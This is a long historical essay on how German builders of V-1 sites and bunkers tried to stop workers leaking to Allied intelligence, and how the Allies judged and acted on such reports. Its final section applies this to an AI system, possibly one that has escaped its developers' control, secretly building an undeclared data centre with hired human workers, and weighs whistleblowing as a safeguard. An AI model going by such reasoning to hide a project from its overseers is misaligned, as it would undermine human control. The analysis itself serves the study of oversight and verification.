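The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the secrets that never did. Grimes also used the size of whole institutions instead of the number of people who knew the secret. This made his estimates of p cautiously low, but he then counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as possible leakers of a faked moon landing. Hagen suggests that a few hundred might have been able to reveal it. The two exaggerations cancel out only if the same share of people knew the secret in each case.

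Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that the whistleblowers in the three scandals worked for the institutions and discovered what was going on, but were not conspirators themselves. Similarly, neither Duchez nor Brunet in Caen was building the Atlantic Wall, so a count of its construction workers would have missed them both.

A worker who copied a drawing had an advantage over one who could only describe what he had seen, since a leak alone may not be enough to expose a secret. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little came of it, whereas Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had documents.

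Finally, p is unlikely to stay the same for years. The magazine Little Atoms made this objection to Grimes, noting that some secrets become less important to keep as time passes. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* draws on the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which depends on what a person would gain and lose by talking. On the OT's sites, this balance shifted as the war turned against Germany. Lemmes notes that working for the Germans could look like clever business in 1941 but became increasingly compromising once an Allied victory seemed likely. Workers probably made similar calculations, and helping the resistance late in the war could offer some protection afterwards.

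For a site with 300 workers, Grimes's values give a 0.1% to 7% chance of exposure per year. These figures are a poor guide to the OT, because his whistleblowers were exposing their own country's institutions to the public, while a French or Polish worker could secretly help an ally against an occupier. The model also leaves out exposure by outsiders, so it doesn't cover networks that sent someone in. Once a network had placed an agent like Comps on a site, the chance of a report depended much more on his skill and luck than on the number of other workers.

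## How the Germans tried to keep secrets by changing the workers

Late in 1943 General Erich Heinemann inspected a V-1 launching site in northern France and was horrified to find French civilians and contractors working there. Heinemann commanded the LXV Army Corps, which was to fire the V-weapons at England. The historian Laurent Thiery, writing for Chemins de mémoire, dates the inspection to the autumn. It can't have been before 28 November, when the Germans created the corps, according to *Division z.V. (Bestand)*, a German archive's catalogue entry on Archivportal-D. *The Flying Bomb* puts Heinemann's tour of the sites in December. By then Comps had copied his drawings at Bois Carré and the RAF had photographed dozens of ski sites.

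Heinemann was therefore too late to keep the ski sites secret, but he did not expect the V-1 before May, so he had about five months to hide their replacements better. In that time the Germans changed who built the launching sites, who could enter them and what they looked like. They also set up a special service to catch people who reported on the sites.

### Passes, guards and letters

Northern France had restricted zones as early as July 1940, when the Germans drew a line from the Somme to the Swiss border and stopped some 600,000 refugees from going home across it. Thiery (2012), in *Les spécificités de la répression judiciaire allemande dans le ressort de l'Oberfeldkommandantur*, describes how the German command in Lille handed out passes a few at a time, so that even the Vichy government needed its approval to appoint officials there. Yet Hollard's cyclists managed to search the Pas-de-Calais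 in 1943, because people in a zone that large had to travel for work and a spy on a bicycle did not stand out.

Under the new rules for individual sites, nobody could enter without a special pass. The Germans also cut leave and mail drastically, moved the headquarters of the V-1 regiment twice within a few months, and for a time gave its commander, Colonel Max Wachtel, a false name.

Limits on leave must have been aimed at German soldiers rather than French labourers, and with good reason. On 30 August 1943 a source had given London the names of the regiment and its commander, and said it would man 108 "catapults". The regiment did not begin moving to France until late October, so a labourer on a French building site could hardly have known all this. Changing the regiment's name did not help much either. On 4 December the French agent Jeannie Rousseau reported that the regiment was moving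 and would now be called "Flak Gruppe Creil".

The OT had its own armed guards, the *Schutzkommandos*, who watched building sites and workers' camps. They could check a pass, search a bag or stop a prisoner from walking away, but they were less useful against someone like Comps, who was allowed in the drawing office. Finding out who was in touch with a network required detectives. Some of the guards were French, and a guard who lived locally could talk to his neighbours as easily as a labourer could.

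### Building without French firms

For the modified sites, the Germans stopped using their usual arrangement of a German main contractor with French subcontractors. *V-1 Launch Sites* (2015), a blog post that cites no sources, gives the most detailed account. Only German military units were to build the new sites, so that the resistance would not find them. The air force supplied a construction battalion, and two army engineer staffs took charge in the Pas-de-Calais and Normandy. These units did not have enough men, so they used convicts for much of the work, assuming they could keep the convicts from talking to outsiders. This was reasonable, since few prisoners anywhere had a way to contact a network.

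The Germans could manage without the French firms because the new design needed so little building. Crews poured concrete foundations for the launching ramp and the compass building, and a platform for the trolley that powered the catapult. The compass building was now a prefabricated wooden shed. Crews kept the missiles in farm buildings or under camouflage nets instead of in ski-shaped stores. A party of forty men could finish a site in about two weeks, whereas Allied photo interpreters had estimated that a ski site took 120 to 140 days.

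Forty men working for two weeks comes to 560 man-days. Twelve such parties, or 480 men, could have built eighty sites in about fourteen weeks. The blog post gives eighty launching sites for the new system, although *The Flying Bomb* puts the plan at about 150.

A smaller workforce also reduces the risk of a leak, whoever the workers are. If each worker has a 0.1% chance of getting a report out, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one report from a site falls from 26% with 300 workers to about 4% with forty. For a whole programme of 480 men, it would be

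1 − 0.999^480 ≈ 38%

compared with near certainty for the ski sites. The sum leaves out a drawback of using the same men repeatedly: each of them would have worked on six or seven sites, so a single informant could have given away more.

The steel ramp, the most revealing part of each site, took seven or eight days to put up, and the Germans brought it in only when the campaign was about to start. Until then, even someone standing on the site saw only a few huts and some concrete foundations.

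### The counter-espionage service at Arras

In December 1943 a special counter-espionage service began work in Arras solely to protect the V-weapons. French intelligence officers later nicknamed it the V-1s' "guardian angel". It consisted of Ast 430, an office of the Abwehr (German military intelligence); Geheime Feldpolizei 716, a military police unit; and a special court attached to Heinemann's corps. It covered the coast from the tip of the Cotentin to the Belgian frontier, and also had to protect the supply trains from Germany. On these matters it could give orders to every other German police force in the area, including the SS security police.

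Four permanent German military courts were already busy in this region, in Arras, Lille and Valenciennes. Thiery found that courts had sentenced more than three-quarters of the people the Germans shot in the Nord and the Pas-de-Calais. The occupiers used such executions to deter saboteurs, so people had to hear about them.

The V-weapons court sat in secret, in turn in Arras, Lille, Paris and Belgium, and never announced whom it had tried or what sentences it had passed. The Germans hid the dead in mass graves at Arras, at Lille and in the cemetery at Ivry, near Paris, and took care to make the bodies hard to identify. The philosopher Jean Cavaillès, who had founded the Cohors-Asturies network, was shot in the citadel at Arras on 5 April 1944. His sister identified his body in June 1945, almost a year after it had been dug up.

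Making people disappear in secret probably deterred others less than a public execution would have, although those who noticed that their friends had vanished were no doubt still frightened. Thiery regards the disappearances as a deliberate way of increasing the terror. The Germans may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to the sites, since a poster announcing that a man had been shot for describing some huts in a wood would have revealed that the huts were important.

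During the eight months of 1944 before the Liberation, the service's work led to 63 executions and about a hundred deportations. About a dozen resistance members disappeared, including Jacques Simon, who represented the *Organisation civile et militaire* (OCM) on the national council of the resistance. The service badly damaged the OCM and its network Centurie, which had handled Duchez's map, as well as Alliance, Cohors-Asturies, Mithridate, Jade-Amicol, Claude François and the Belgian network Zéro-France.

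The victims Thiery names were resistance leaders, not men from the building sites. This suggests that the service did most of its damage to the routes that carried reports to London. Arresting one contact could cut off reports from workers the Germans had never identified. If a network has a contact at one site in twenty and the police arrest half of these contacts, the chance of a report from any one site roughly halves, even if the workers are as willing to report as before.

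A French intelligence report of 31 October 1945 concluded that the service had made the areas it watched "very difficult to access". The report drew on interrogations of the service's own agents, who might have exaggerated their success, but the French also knew which networks they had lost, and Thiery accepts the report's conclusion. The death toll is weaker evidence because it does not measure how many spies the service caught around the sites. The Germans had arrested Cavaillès in Paris in August 1943, more than three months before the service began work, and they brought other prisoners to the north from all over France.

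British evidence also suggests this. According to *The Flying Bomb*, the Germans intercepted some intelligence on its way to London and captured several "workers" who had served the Allies very well. "Workers" here probably means agents rather than labourers.

### Repairs for show

The French labourers still employed at the ski sites could expose the decoy work there, because they would soon notice if half their gang left and the cement stopped coming, and they might tell someone. The Germans therefore withdrew them as quietly as they could, so that the sites would still seem important.

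The Germans had already begun something similar at Siracourt, in the Pas-de-Calais, the site of one of four huge V-1 bunkers code-named *Wasserwerk* ("waterworks"). *Wasserwerk Siracourt* (Livesey, 2008) quotes the war diary of Wachtel's regiment on a meeting of 12 November 1943, where a colonel from Hitler's headquarters said that work on the bunkers would stop because they were impossible to camouflage, would probably be bombed before they were finished, and took too much labour and material. A skeleton crew was to stay at Siracourt so that Allied intelligence would think the work was continuing.

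It is less clear whether everyone followed this decision. According to *The Flying Bomb*, Heinemann still could not stop work on the bunkers in December because his superiors were so attached to them. The war diary is good evidence of what the regiment heard in November, but other offices may have kept building in earnest for longer.

The Allies saw repairs at the bombed sites but did not know whether the Germans meant to use them. The Army Air Forces in World War II records different postwar explanations from two leaders of the V-2 programme. General Walter Dornberger recalled Hitler saying that bombs dropped on these sites would not fall on Germany. Wernher von Braun thought that "Todt" had continued the work to show that it could build under heavy bombing. He must have meant the organisation, since Fritz Todt had died in 1942. Both men worked on the army's rocket rather than the air force's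 flying bomb, so neither is an ideal witness on the ski sites.

Whatever the motive, the repairs attracted bombs. The Allies dropped 20,000 tons on the abandoned ski sites, more than the Germans had aimed at London in the eight months of the Blitz, and another 8,000 tons on the bunkers and other underground works. Livesey gives the losses from bombing the *Wasserwerk* bunkers as 154 aircraft and 771 airmen, but these figures seem far too high for four targets and probably cover all the V-weapon bombing.

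The deception was still having an effect just before the V-1 attack. On 11 June the British Air Staff expected that the surviving ski sites might fire as many V-1s as eight completed sites could.

### What London still found out

Agents noticed the new type of launching site almost as soon as building began, and reported it, although only vaguely, in February 1944. However, according to Air Marshal Hill's despatch in The London Gazette (1948), the Germans later told the British that they had started building in March. Perhaps they began a few sites before the main programme, or misremembered the date.

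The informants could have been people living near the sites rather than workers. The Germans liked to build the sites beside farms and use the farm buildings, so French people still lived nearby after the French builders had been replaced. Władysław Ważny's team may have relied on these neighbours.

On 27 April an aerial photograph finally showed a modified site, at Belhamelin near Cherbourg. Interpreters had located 20 such sites by the middle of May, 61 by 6 June and 66 by 12 June. NCAP gives 156 for the last date, but Hill and both official histories give 66. The higher figure may be a misprint, or a confusion with the roughly 150 sites that the Germans planned.

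About ten weeks passed between the agents' first reports and the first photograph. In October 1943, an aircraft had photographed Bois Carré within days of an agent's description. The later delay was probably due to the loss of informants inside the sites, since pilots could not find a site from a vague report. No one seems to have drawn the buildings, as Comps had. But the new security measures were only part of the reason. With the Normandy landings approaching, most reconnaissance flights had other targets, and the interpreters looking for V-1 sites often had to search old photographs, as NCAP explains.

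By 12 June the Allies had nevertheless located more modified sites than the 54 or 55 from which the Germans were ready to fire. The two groups may not have matched exactly, because the Allies also counted sites around Cherbourg and missed some of the best-camouflaged sites. Still, the Germans had failed to keep most of the positions secret.

The sites survived largely because they were poor targets, with few buildings to aim at. On 27 May, British Typhoon fighter-bombers made a trial attack on one, but had trouble finding it and did little damage. The Allied air forces were also busy preparing for the invasion, and did not attack the modified sites again until the V-1s started to arrive.

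The Germans were more successful in hiding when the sites would be ready. By delivering the ramps at the last moment, they reduced the warning from weeks to hours. In the same paper of 11 June, the Air Staff thought the modified sites would probably not be fit for large-scale use for some weeks. That day, aircraft photographed nine of them for the first time in a week, and rails had appeared on the ramps at four. An intelligence chief warned the Chiefs of Staff the next morning, and the first missiles took off less than a day later.

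The Germans also hid the missiles well. The Allies had located eight "supply sites", but the Germans were now using underground depots at Nucourt and Saint-Leu-d'Esserent. The second part of *The Flying Bomb* records that when the V-1 attack began, American bombers hit two of the empty supply sites instead of the depots.

One useful warning did get through on 10 June, when a Belgian agent reported a trainload of V-1s passing through Ghent. The new building arrangements could not protect Ghent, which lay beyond the frontier where the Arras service's main area ended.

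### Leaks, cameras or bombs?

The sources give several reasons why the Germans redesigned the launching sites, and concern about French workers talking was only one of them. The London Gazette gives Hill's view that the Germans had realised how vulnerable the ski sites were to bombing. NCAP puts more weight on the ski-shaped buildings, which Heinemann thought could not be hidden from aerial photography. *The Flying Bomb* lists Heinemann's objections to the elaborate design, the obvious buildings and the poor use of natural cover before his complaint about potential spies.

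NCAP also says that he acted after "devastating" air attacks, which overstates what the bombing had achieved by December. But he could see that the buildings were conspicuous and that the bombers had found them, which was enough reason to act before all the sites were wrecked.

The changes in design and workforce are best explained separately. The Germans removed the ski-shaped buildings in response to photography and bombing, since the buildings would have looked just as odd from the air if German soldiers had built them. They used soldiers and convicts in response to leaks, because employees of French firms could have reported the positions of the modified sites even without ski-shaped buildings to describe. The Arras service was also a response to leaks. The two changes helped each other because a site with hardly any concrete needed few builders, and the Germans had few builders they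 trusted.

### What secrecy cost

The Germans could do without French firms when building a few huts and foundations in a wood, but not for larger works. The Siracourt bunker was to be 212 metres long and contain about 5,000 tons of steel. A few hundred soldiers and convicts could not have built it in time to be useful, let alone the Atlantic Wall. For large concrete works, the Germans had to use many foreign workers and accept the risk that some would talk.

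The modified sites were quick to build, but switching to them still wasted much of the labour already spent on 96 ski sites. Repairs took more labour, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes large workforces repairing sites, most of which would never fire a missile. This may have been worthwhile for the Germans, given how many bombs the repairs attracted.

The loss of firepower is harder to measure. According to NCAP, the Germans had planned to launch 2,000 V-1s a day from the ski sites but could launch at most 300 a day from the modified sites. That limit of 300 is too low, because on the night of 15–16 June the Germans aimed about 294 missiles at London and Southampton in only fourteen hours. But they could not keep this up, and by mid-July they had launched about 4,000, or roughly 130 a day.

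The ski sites would not have fired 2,000 missiles a day that summer either, because production and transport were the tighter limits. In the six days before the campaign, the depots sent out 873 missiles, enough for about ten hours at that rate.

Two-thirds of the new sites that were ready to fire on 12 June had never launched a trial shot, partly because of the rush and partly because Wachtel could not get enough dummy missiles. He had orders to launch about 500 V-1s that night. Fifteen minutes before the opening salvo he learned that none of his sites could fire, because their safety equipment had not arrived, and his crews launched only ten. Late supplies caused most of this trouble, though bringing in the ramps so late must have added to it. The setback was minor, since the regiment was firing in earnest three nights later.

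Keeping builders ignorant of a project's purpose can do more lasting harm. Livesey found that the OT's designers were never told what the *Wasserwerk* bunkers were for. Wachtel and his officers saw the designs only in late August 1943, about when construction began. Crews had to set each V-1's compass away from iron, and they could not have done this inside because the walls and roof contained so much steel. They would have had to take every missile several hundred yards away, spend twenty to thirty minutes on its compass, and fire it soon afterwards. With one compass stand, setting the compasses of the 150 missiles a bunker was meant to hold would have taken 50 to 75 hours, all in the open.

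Livesey concludes that nobody could have launched the weapon from the bunkers. Albert Speer told a British investigator after the war that they were for storage, which would make the compass problem less serious. But if the Germans intended to launch from them, a designer who knew the weapon contained a compass could have pointed out the mistake before the builders poured the concrete.

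## From report to action: the U-boat bases and Watten

Reports on German building works kept reaching London despite the Arras service, but the Allies still had to believe them and act in time. The Allies had good information about the U-boat bases, but this did not stop the concrete work. At Watten, they wrecked the plan for a huge bunker without knowing its purpose, and killed many of the people building it.

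### How London judged a report

R. V. Jones described his method in a 1947 lecture that the CIA reprinted. British intelligence usually had some people collect information and others piece it together. Reports came in by source, so one agent's letter might cover a gun, a train and a rumour, but staff had to sort the information by subject before sending it out. Jones thought this re-sorting caused most of the difficulty. His small section handled both collection and analysis, so the person studying a shadow on an aerial photograph might also remember an agent's sketch.

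A source's record was an obvious basis for judging a report, but most workers had none. In Jones's experience, times of alarm produced many "casual sources", and much of what they offered was useless. The anonymous Oslo letter of November 1939 was an exception. Many people thought the Germans had planted it, because they believed no one man could have known so much. Jones decided to trust it, and it helped him work out how a new German bombing aid measured an aircraft's distance by radio. The British were already jamming this aid when the Germans first relied on it to mark targets. As more of the weapons in the letter appeared, its unknown writer acquired a very good record. A labourer who sent one report about one bunker would rarely have the chance to build such a record.

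Agreement between sources could make up for a missing record, but only if the sources were independent. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a site is important at 1 to 10, and thinks that a certain kind of report is six times as likely to come from an important site as from an unimportant one. After n independent reports, the odds are

(1/10) × 6ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, one worker's report raises the chance that a site is important from 9% to 38%, a second independent report raises it to 78%, and a third to 96%. If the second worker is only repeating what the first told him, the chance stays at 38%. This problem arose with labourers who lived in the same camp and heard the same gossip.

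The British also checked reports by taking new photographs. In the search for German radar, Jones's section started with photographs of stations on the coast. It then asked agents to look for similar equipment inland, and sent aircraft to photograph the places they named and to listen for transmissions. By Jones's count, the British found about 740 stations in occupied Europe and missed no more than six. The same sequence worked at Bois Carré, but it was less helpful when nobody knew what the structure on the ground was supposed to look like.

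When sceptics suggested that the rocket at Peenemünde was a hoax, Jones produced a routine circular about petrol coupons from a clerk in the German air ministry. The clerk had addressed it to the air force's experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and had listed Peenemünde above some that the British knew to be important. The circular was convincing because the clerk could hardly have expected the British to read it, and so had no reason to deceive them.

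Jones also warned against raising an alarm too early. In spring 1943 another intelligence section raised one about the rocket, and by May many people expected 80-ton rockets to hit London within weeks. Jones had the same facts but told only a few senior officers and looked for more evidence. His caution made sense for a weapon that nobody yet knew how to stop. Such caution is riskier with a building, because the roof may be finished before anyone works out what is underneath.

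Even a correct report might not lead to action. Jones's section argued for at least six months that bombers should drop strips of metallised paper to confuse German radar. Bomber Command was slow to accept that night fighters, rather than anti-aircraft guns, caused most of its losses. Jones was describing disputes he had won, and he said less about his own mistakes.

### What the dockyard at Lorient reported

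The Germans built the U-boat shelters quickly. Work at Saint-Nazaire began in February 1941, and the first pens were in use by the end of June. Work at La Pallice began in April, and the main shelter was ready for its first boats six months later. Reports therefore had to reach the Allies within a few months if they were to bomb a shelter before its roof was finished.

The best evidence of reporting in those months comes from dockyard staff rather than building workers. Jacques Stosskopf was in charge of new ships at the Lorient naval dockyard. The fullest account of him is Pôle Jean Moulin's *Jacques Stosskopf, Yves Rigoine de Fougerolles, et Emile Audran*, a history of the Alliance network in Brittany that relies partly on colleagues' testimony. Stosskopf spoke fluent German but at first refused to use it with the occupiers. After Commander Trautmann, an intelligence officer at the French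 naval staff in Vichy, recruited him, he began to pose as a collaborator. He did it so convincingly that the dockyard workers hated him. In October 1942 a crowd jeered as he left with a convoy of men the Germans had picked to work in Germany.

Stosskopf went to Vichy every two or three months and usually reported from memory. Once or twice he brought documents, including the first designs for the U-boat shelters. Trautmann left his post on 1 July 1941, so the designs probably reached him while the shelters were still under construction. A French army intelligence officer passed Trautmann's material to two officers at the embassy of the United States, which was still neutral. It is unclear whether or when the designs reached the RAF.

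In November 1941 a young engineer whom Stosskopf had sent into the base saw that two of its main shelters, Keroman I and II, were finished. By then it was too late to bomb them before they had roofs.

Some of the men pouring the concrete may also have reported on its progress. But the clearest case of a manual worker acting as a source at Lorient is a labourer on a dredger in front of the U-boat base, who took photographs with a small camera that Émile Audran had given him. The labourer belonged to a second group, which Audran began to build up for Alliance at the end of 1942. Audran was a specialist in reinforced concrete who worked for the French navy, and he recruited mostly from its works department, which was building coastal batteries for the Germans. His recruits included draughtsmen and the director's secretary, so they could send plans of the batteries.

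Apparently neither Stosskopf nor Audran knew that the other worked for Alliance, so if both reported the same U-boat leaving port, London had two independent observations.

### A source on the boats

Stosskopf reported mainly on the U-boats themselves. The Germans hid the boats' numbers, but each boat had a painted emblem, and when it came home it flew a white pennant for each cargo ship it had sunk and a red one for each warship. Stosskopf identified each boat and its captain by comparing the emblems with the Germans' work orders to the French dockyard. A crane operator who removed the periscopes gave him more information. He once reported that a boat the Allies had counted as sunk had returned to Lorient damaged.

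When the Germans occupied southern France in November 1942, he lost his route through Vichy. He joined Alliance, probably in December, and a transmitter in Brest then sent news of U-boat movements to the British every day.

Stosskopf reported through Vichy for much of the time he watched the boats, and he kept notes. Chemins de mémoire's *Jacques Stosskopf* gives a simpler version, in which he watched them for four years and recited their movements to Alliance from memory. After the Germans arrested him on 21 February 1944, his wife and a colleague burned a large envelope of papers he had updated every day. Stosskopf had received a warning but stayed because he feared that escaping would endanger his informants. The Germans executed him on 1 September 1944 but left his informants in the dockyard alone.

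Stosskopf was on site, had papers and intended to gather intelligence, but he was neither a conscript nor a builder. His success is therefore weak evidence of what a labourer on the shelters could have reported. The effect of his reports is also hard to judge, because the British decrypted a good deal of U-boat radio traffic. Any action based on his reports would have taken place at sea and left no trace at Lorient.

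### Should the RAF have bombed the unfinished shelters?

After the war, critics including Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, argued that the British had missed their chance to destroy the shelters in 1941, when the foundations lay open and the roofs were not yet in place. Later events seem to support them. The Allies dropped about 9,500 tonnes of bombs on Brest, 6,800 on Lorient and 5,100 on Saint-Nazaire. The bombing largely destroyed all three towns, but the shelters are still standing. The RAF had no bomb that could seriously threaten the finished roofs until it used the six-ton Tallboy against them in August 1944.

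U-boat facilities became a bombing priority for the RAF in March 1941. The campaign lasted four months and coincided with the building work. But much of the effort went into attacking German warships at Brest, and crews could rarely hit a particular building at night.

In August 1941 a report by D. M. Butt showed how inaccurate the bombing was. Butt found that about two in three of the crews thought to have attacked the French ports had come within five miles of their target, compared with one in four over Germany. Even crews within five miles could miss by too much to damage a shelter, since a bomb that fell a mile away did it no harm. But an article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, is too harsh about the raids on the French ports when it claims that the overwhelming majority of crews never came within miles of their target.

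The Watten raid gives a rough idea of what the RAF could have achieved. American crews dropped 374 bombs there in daylight, and five hit the target, or 1.3%. On one night in March 1942 the RAF sent 27 aircraft to Saint-Nazaire. If each had carried six bombs and aimed them at the shelters as accurately as the Americans did at Watten, the expected number of hits would have been

27 × 6 × 0.013 ≈ 2

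A U-boat shelter was a bigger target than the Watten bunker, but night bombing was much less accurate, so even an estimate of two hits is probably too high.

The critics have a better case if the aim was to delay the shelters. Raids held up supplies, destroyed machinery and harassed the workers even when the bombs missed the concrete. More raids in spring 1941 might have kept U-boats in the open for a few more weeks, but they probably could not have stopped the building. Better reports from workers would not have helped much, because the British already knew where the ports were and lacked the means to hit a shelter.

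### "Enormous trenches" at Watten

In 1943 the Allies had another chance to bomb a giant shelter before its roof was on, this time the V-2 bunker at Watten. The Germans planned to store up to 108 rockets there and launch up to 36 a day. In early April, within weeks of the start of work, an agent reported "enormous trenches" at the site.

The agent may have been a worker, but anyone with a view through the trees could have seen trenches. News could certainly get out. More than 35,000 foreign workers passed through the site's two camps, and up to three escaped each day with outside help. The commandant reportedly complained about how hard they were to guard.

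In mid-May an aircraft photographed a large clearing in the woods, served by a railway and a canal. The photograph confirmed what the agent had seen, but interpreters thought the site might be a gravel pit. This was a sensible guess, because there were gravel and sand quarries nearby and deep excavations look much the same whatever they are for. A labourer or lorry driver who knew nothing about rockets could have corrected the mistake by reporting that cement and steel were going in and no gravel was coming out.

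Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell admitted he had little idea what the large structures in northern France were, but argued that if the enemy thought them worth building, they were worth destroying. At the end of May the Chiefs of Staff ordered attacks on them. But in August, when Duncan Sandys urged an attack on Watten, the Air Staff still suspected it was only a protected operations room. Bombers attacked Watten on 27 August, nearly five months after the agent's report.

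Cherwell's rule suited Watten better than Jones's advice to wait until the danger was clear. Even in 1945, after the British had captured the bunker, their investigators wrongly concluded that it had no offensive role. If the British had waited for a full explanation, the Germans would have had time to finish it. But Cherwell's rule could also lead the British to bomb any large building site, with great harm to the people nearby.

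Sir Malcolm McAlpine, who chaired a large British construction company, advised the planners to attack while the concrete was still setting. About 35% of the bunker was complete when the bombers came. According to another article on Weapons and Warfare, which lists no author or sources, the raid did little damage and the Germans continued building. But Walter Dornberger, who ran the V-2 programme, remembered a heap of wreckage that was beyond saving within days, once the concrete had hardened.

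Both descriptions are partly right. According to Chemins de mémoire's *Eperlecques bunker*, work resumed, but on a plant to make liquid oxygen for the rockets. German engineers gave up the northern part, where crews had just poured concrete for the railway station. For the southern part, they cast a roof five metres thick on the ground, then jacked it up and built the walls beneath it. The raid therefore ended Watten's use as a launching base, but not the building work. It also supports the critics on one point about the U-boat shelters by showing how vulnerable unfinished concrete could be. But the raid took more than 180 heavy bombers in daylight, a force the RAF could not have sent in 1941.

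### Did the planners try to spare the workers?

The usual account is that the Allies timed the raid to avoid killing the workers. Weapons and Warfare reports that the planners used information from the French resistance to time the raid for 18:30, when a shift change would leave the site empty. But construction was behind schedule, so the contractors had kept the day shift on, and hundreds of people died.

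The hour of the raid roughly fits only if all the reported times use the same clock. Hangar Thirteen's *27 August 1943*, a page on the American 384th Bomb Group, puts that group over the target at 18:52, and the whole attack lasted from 18:46 to 19:41. These times are presumably British, and clocks in occupied France were an hour ahead that week because Britain had ended double summer time on 15 August. If the shift changed at 18:30 French time, the first bombs fell more than an hour too late, whether or not any workers stayed on. The article does not specify whether its times are British or French. It also says that the first aircraft arrived "as scheduled" at 18:45, which does not match a plan for 18:30.

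Even perfect timing would have done little to protect the workers. The site worked around the clock in twelve-hour shifts of 3,000 to 4,000 men. The camps were about 2 km away, or 25 minutes on foot. If the new shift set out only after the old one stopped work, the site might have been nearly empty for half an hour. But the bombing lasted 55 minutes, and most of the bombs missed, so men on the road were in danger too.

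The two aims also conflicted. Concrete is most vulnerable soon after a crew has poured it, and the crew cannot easily leave a large section half finished. Planning the attack for when the concrete was fresh therefore made it more likely that people would be working there. The planners may well have tried to limit the deaths, but the day shift's overtime cannot fully explain why so many workers died.

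Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the dead. Luc Vandevelde, a Dutch prisoner of war at the camp, gave a figure of more than 1,500 after three attacks by over 320 bombers in 1943. Records of the three raids add up to 323 bombers. A prisoner on the ground could hardly have counted them that accurately, so he or someone else probably took the bomber figure from later research. The death toll may have a different origin, and it seems high, since it would be nearly half of a full shift. A leaflet from the town of Watten (2024) gives 25 civilian deaths from the raids of 1943 and 1944, but this apparently covers only local residents.

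Accounts of the raid often call the victims slave labourers. Chemins de mémoire dates the arrival of deportees and prisoners to November, although other accounts list prisoners of war among the workers without giving an arrival date. Many of those killed in August were probably requisitioned Frenchmen and foreign civilians. They also worked under threat, but some may have had more contact with people outside than the later prisoners.

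### Bombs on the informant's own workplace

Jones believed that an intelligence officer had a duty to get his sources' information used. In the lecture reprinted by the CIA, he said that nothing demoralised a source more than inaction, and that seeing direct action was often the only reward a source could receive. Such action was more dangerous for a labourer who reported his own building site than for an agent who noted the position of a radar station and went home, because the labourer and everyone on his shift might be there when the bombs fell. At Peenemünde, too, foreign labourers probably made up most of the dead.

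Workers could also be in danger at home. On 31 January 1944, bombs aimed at the Siracourt bunker hit two buildings in Croix-en-Ternois, the village where its builders lived. Weapons and Warfare suggests that attacks on V-weapon targets caused perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 to 70,000 civilian deaths from bombing in France, though this is only a rough guess. Most of the people killed in these attacks had presumably not passed on any intelligence.

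The raids could also disrupt the Allies' sources. According to Pôle Jean Moulin, the destruction of Lorient in early 1943 forced the works department to move to Hennebont, and Audran had to reorganise his group. Stosskopf moved to Quimper and took the day's information home each evening.

The danger probably discouraged some workers from reporting, especially those with friends or relatives on the site. A placed agent could copy the drawings and try to leave before the bombers came, but a man who had taken an OT job to avoid labour service in Germany risked being sent there if he left. Camp prisoners were not free to leave, though raids gave some of them a chance to escape. Guards at Watten often ran for cover and left the workers unattended, and many got away, including a man whose son, Jim Aulich, later wrote about the camp.

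An informant could try to protect the other workers by reporting where the camps were and when the shifts changed. The camp locations would stay accurate for months, but the shift times could be out of date before they reached London, because a foreman could extend a shift with an hour's notice and a courier might need weeks to make the journey. To time a raid safely, the planners would have needed a source at Watten who could radio them the same afternoon.

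## Whether an AI-directed project that needs human workers would leak

The Germans could not build the Atlantic Wall without foreign workers, and some people on and around the sites gave information to the Allies. An AI system with a physical project might depend on people in much the same way. For example, it might need them to build, supply or maintain an undeclared data centre that the authorities would stop if they understood what it was. The system might be serving a few people who want to keep the project secret, or it might have escaped its developers' control.

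No one has documented an AI-directed project of this kind, so the evidence has to come from comparisons with the wartime sites, AI companies' own staff, and a website through which AI systems already hire people. The same six premises apply, from the project needing people on site to someone acting on their reports in time, but the weak points are different.

### Warning and restraint

The main case for treating dependence on people as a safeguard is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or tell others about them. Building a large military force takes many people a long time, so Forethought considers it virtually impossible to do secretly today. Forethought warns that AI could remove this check by replacing the people.

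The wartime record is better evidence that workers would warn outsiders about a project than that they would hold it back. Plans and descriptions did get out, but French industry still delivered most German orders by value. Forethought is largely concerned with soldiers who might be ordered to attack their own government, and those soldiers have a more obvious reason to refuse than construction workers do. An AI-directed building project would probably get its concrete poured even if a few workers talked, so the safeguard depends mostly on what happens after they talk.

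Some proposals for international agreements on AI would deliberately use such warnings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check each other's compliance. Three rely on technology in or around AI chips, and the others on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Large AI models take many people to develop. By the paper's count, OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, close to the 300 workers on the building site in the earlier example, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

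A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds that the mere possibility of whistleblowing would help deter violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. However, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A violator could use a small, carefully vetted group, much as the Germans did at the modified V-1 sites.

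### Would it need people, and for how long?

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, already pay people to do things the agents can't. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents advertise for workers. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer when supplies ran low.

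*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) reports that the site had hundreds of thousands of workers by March. If both figures are roughly right, there were well over ten workers for each ad, so an AI system with money to spend would probably not be short of applicants. But the figures give little indication of how much work people did. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. The company's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, mentions data-collection jobs and an AI-managed laundromat, both very different from a construction site.

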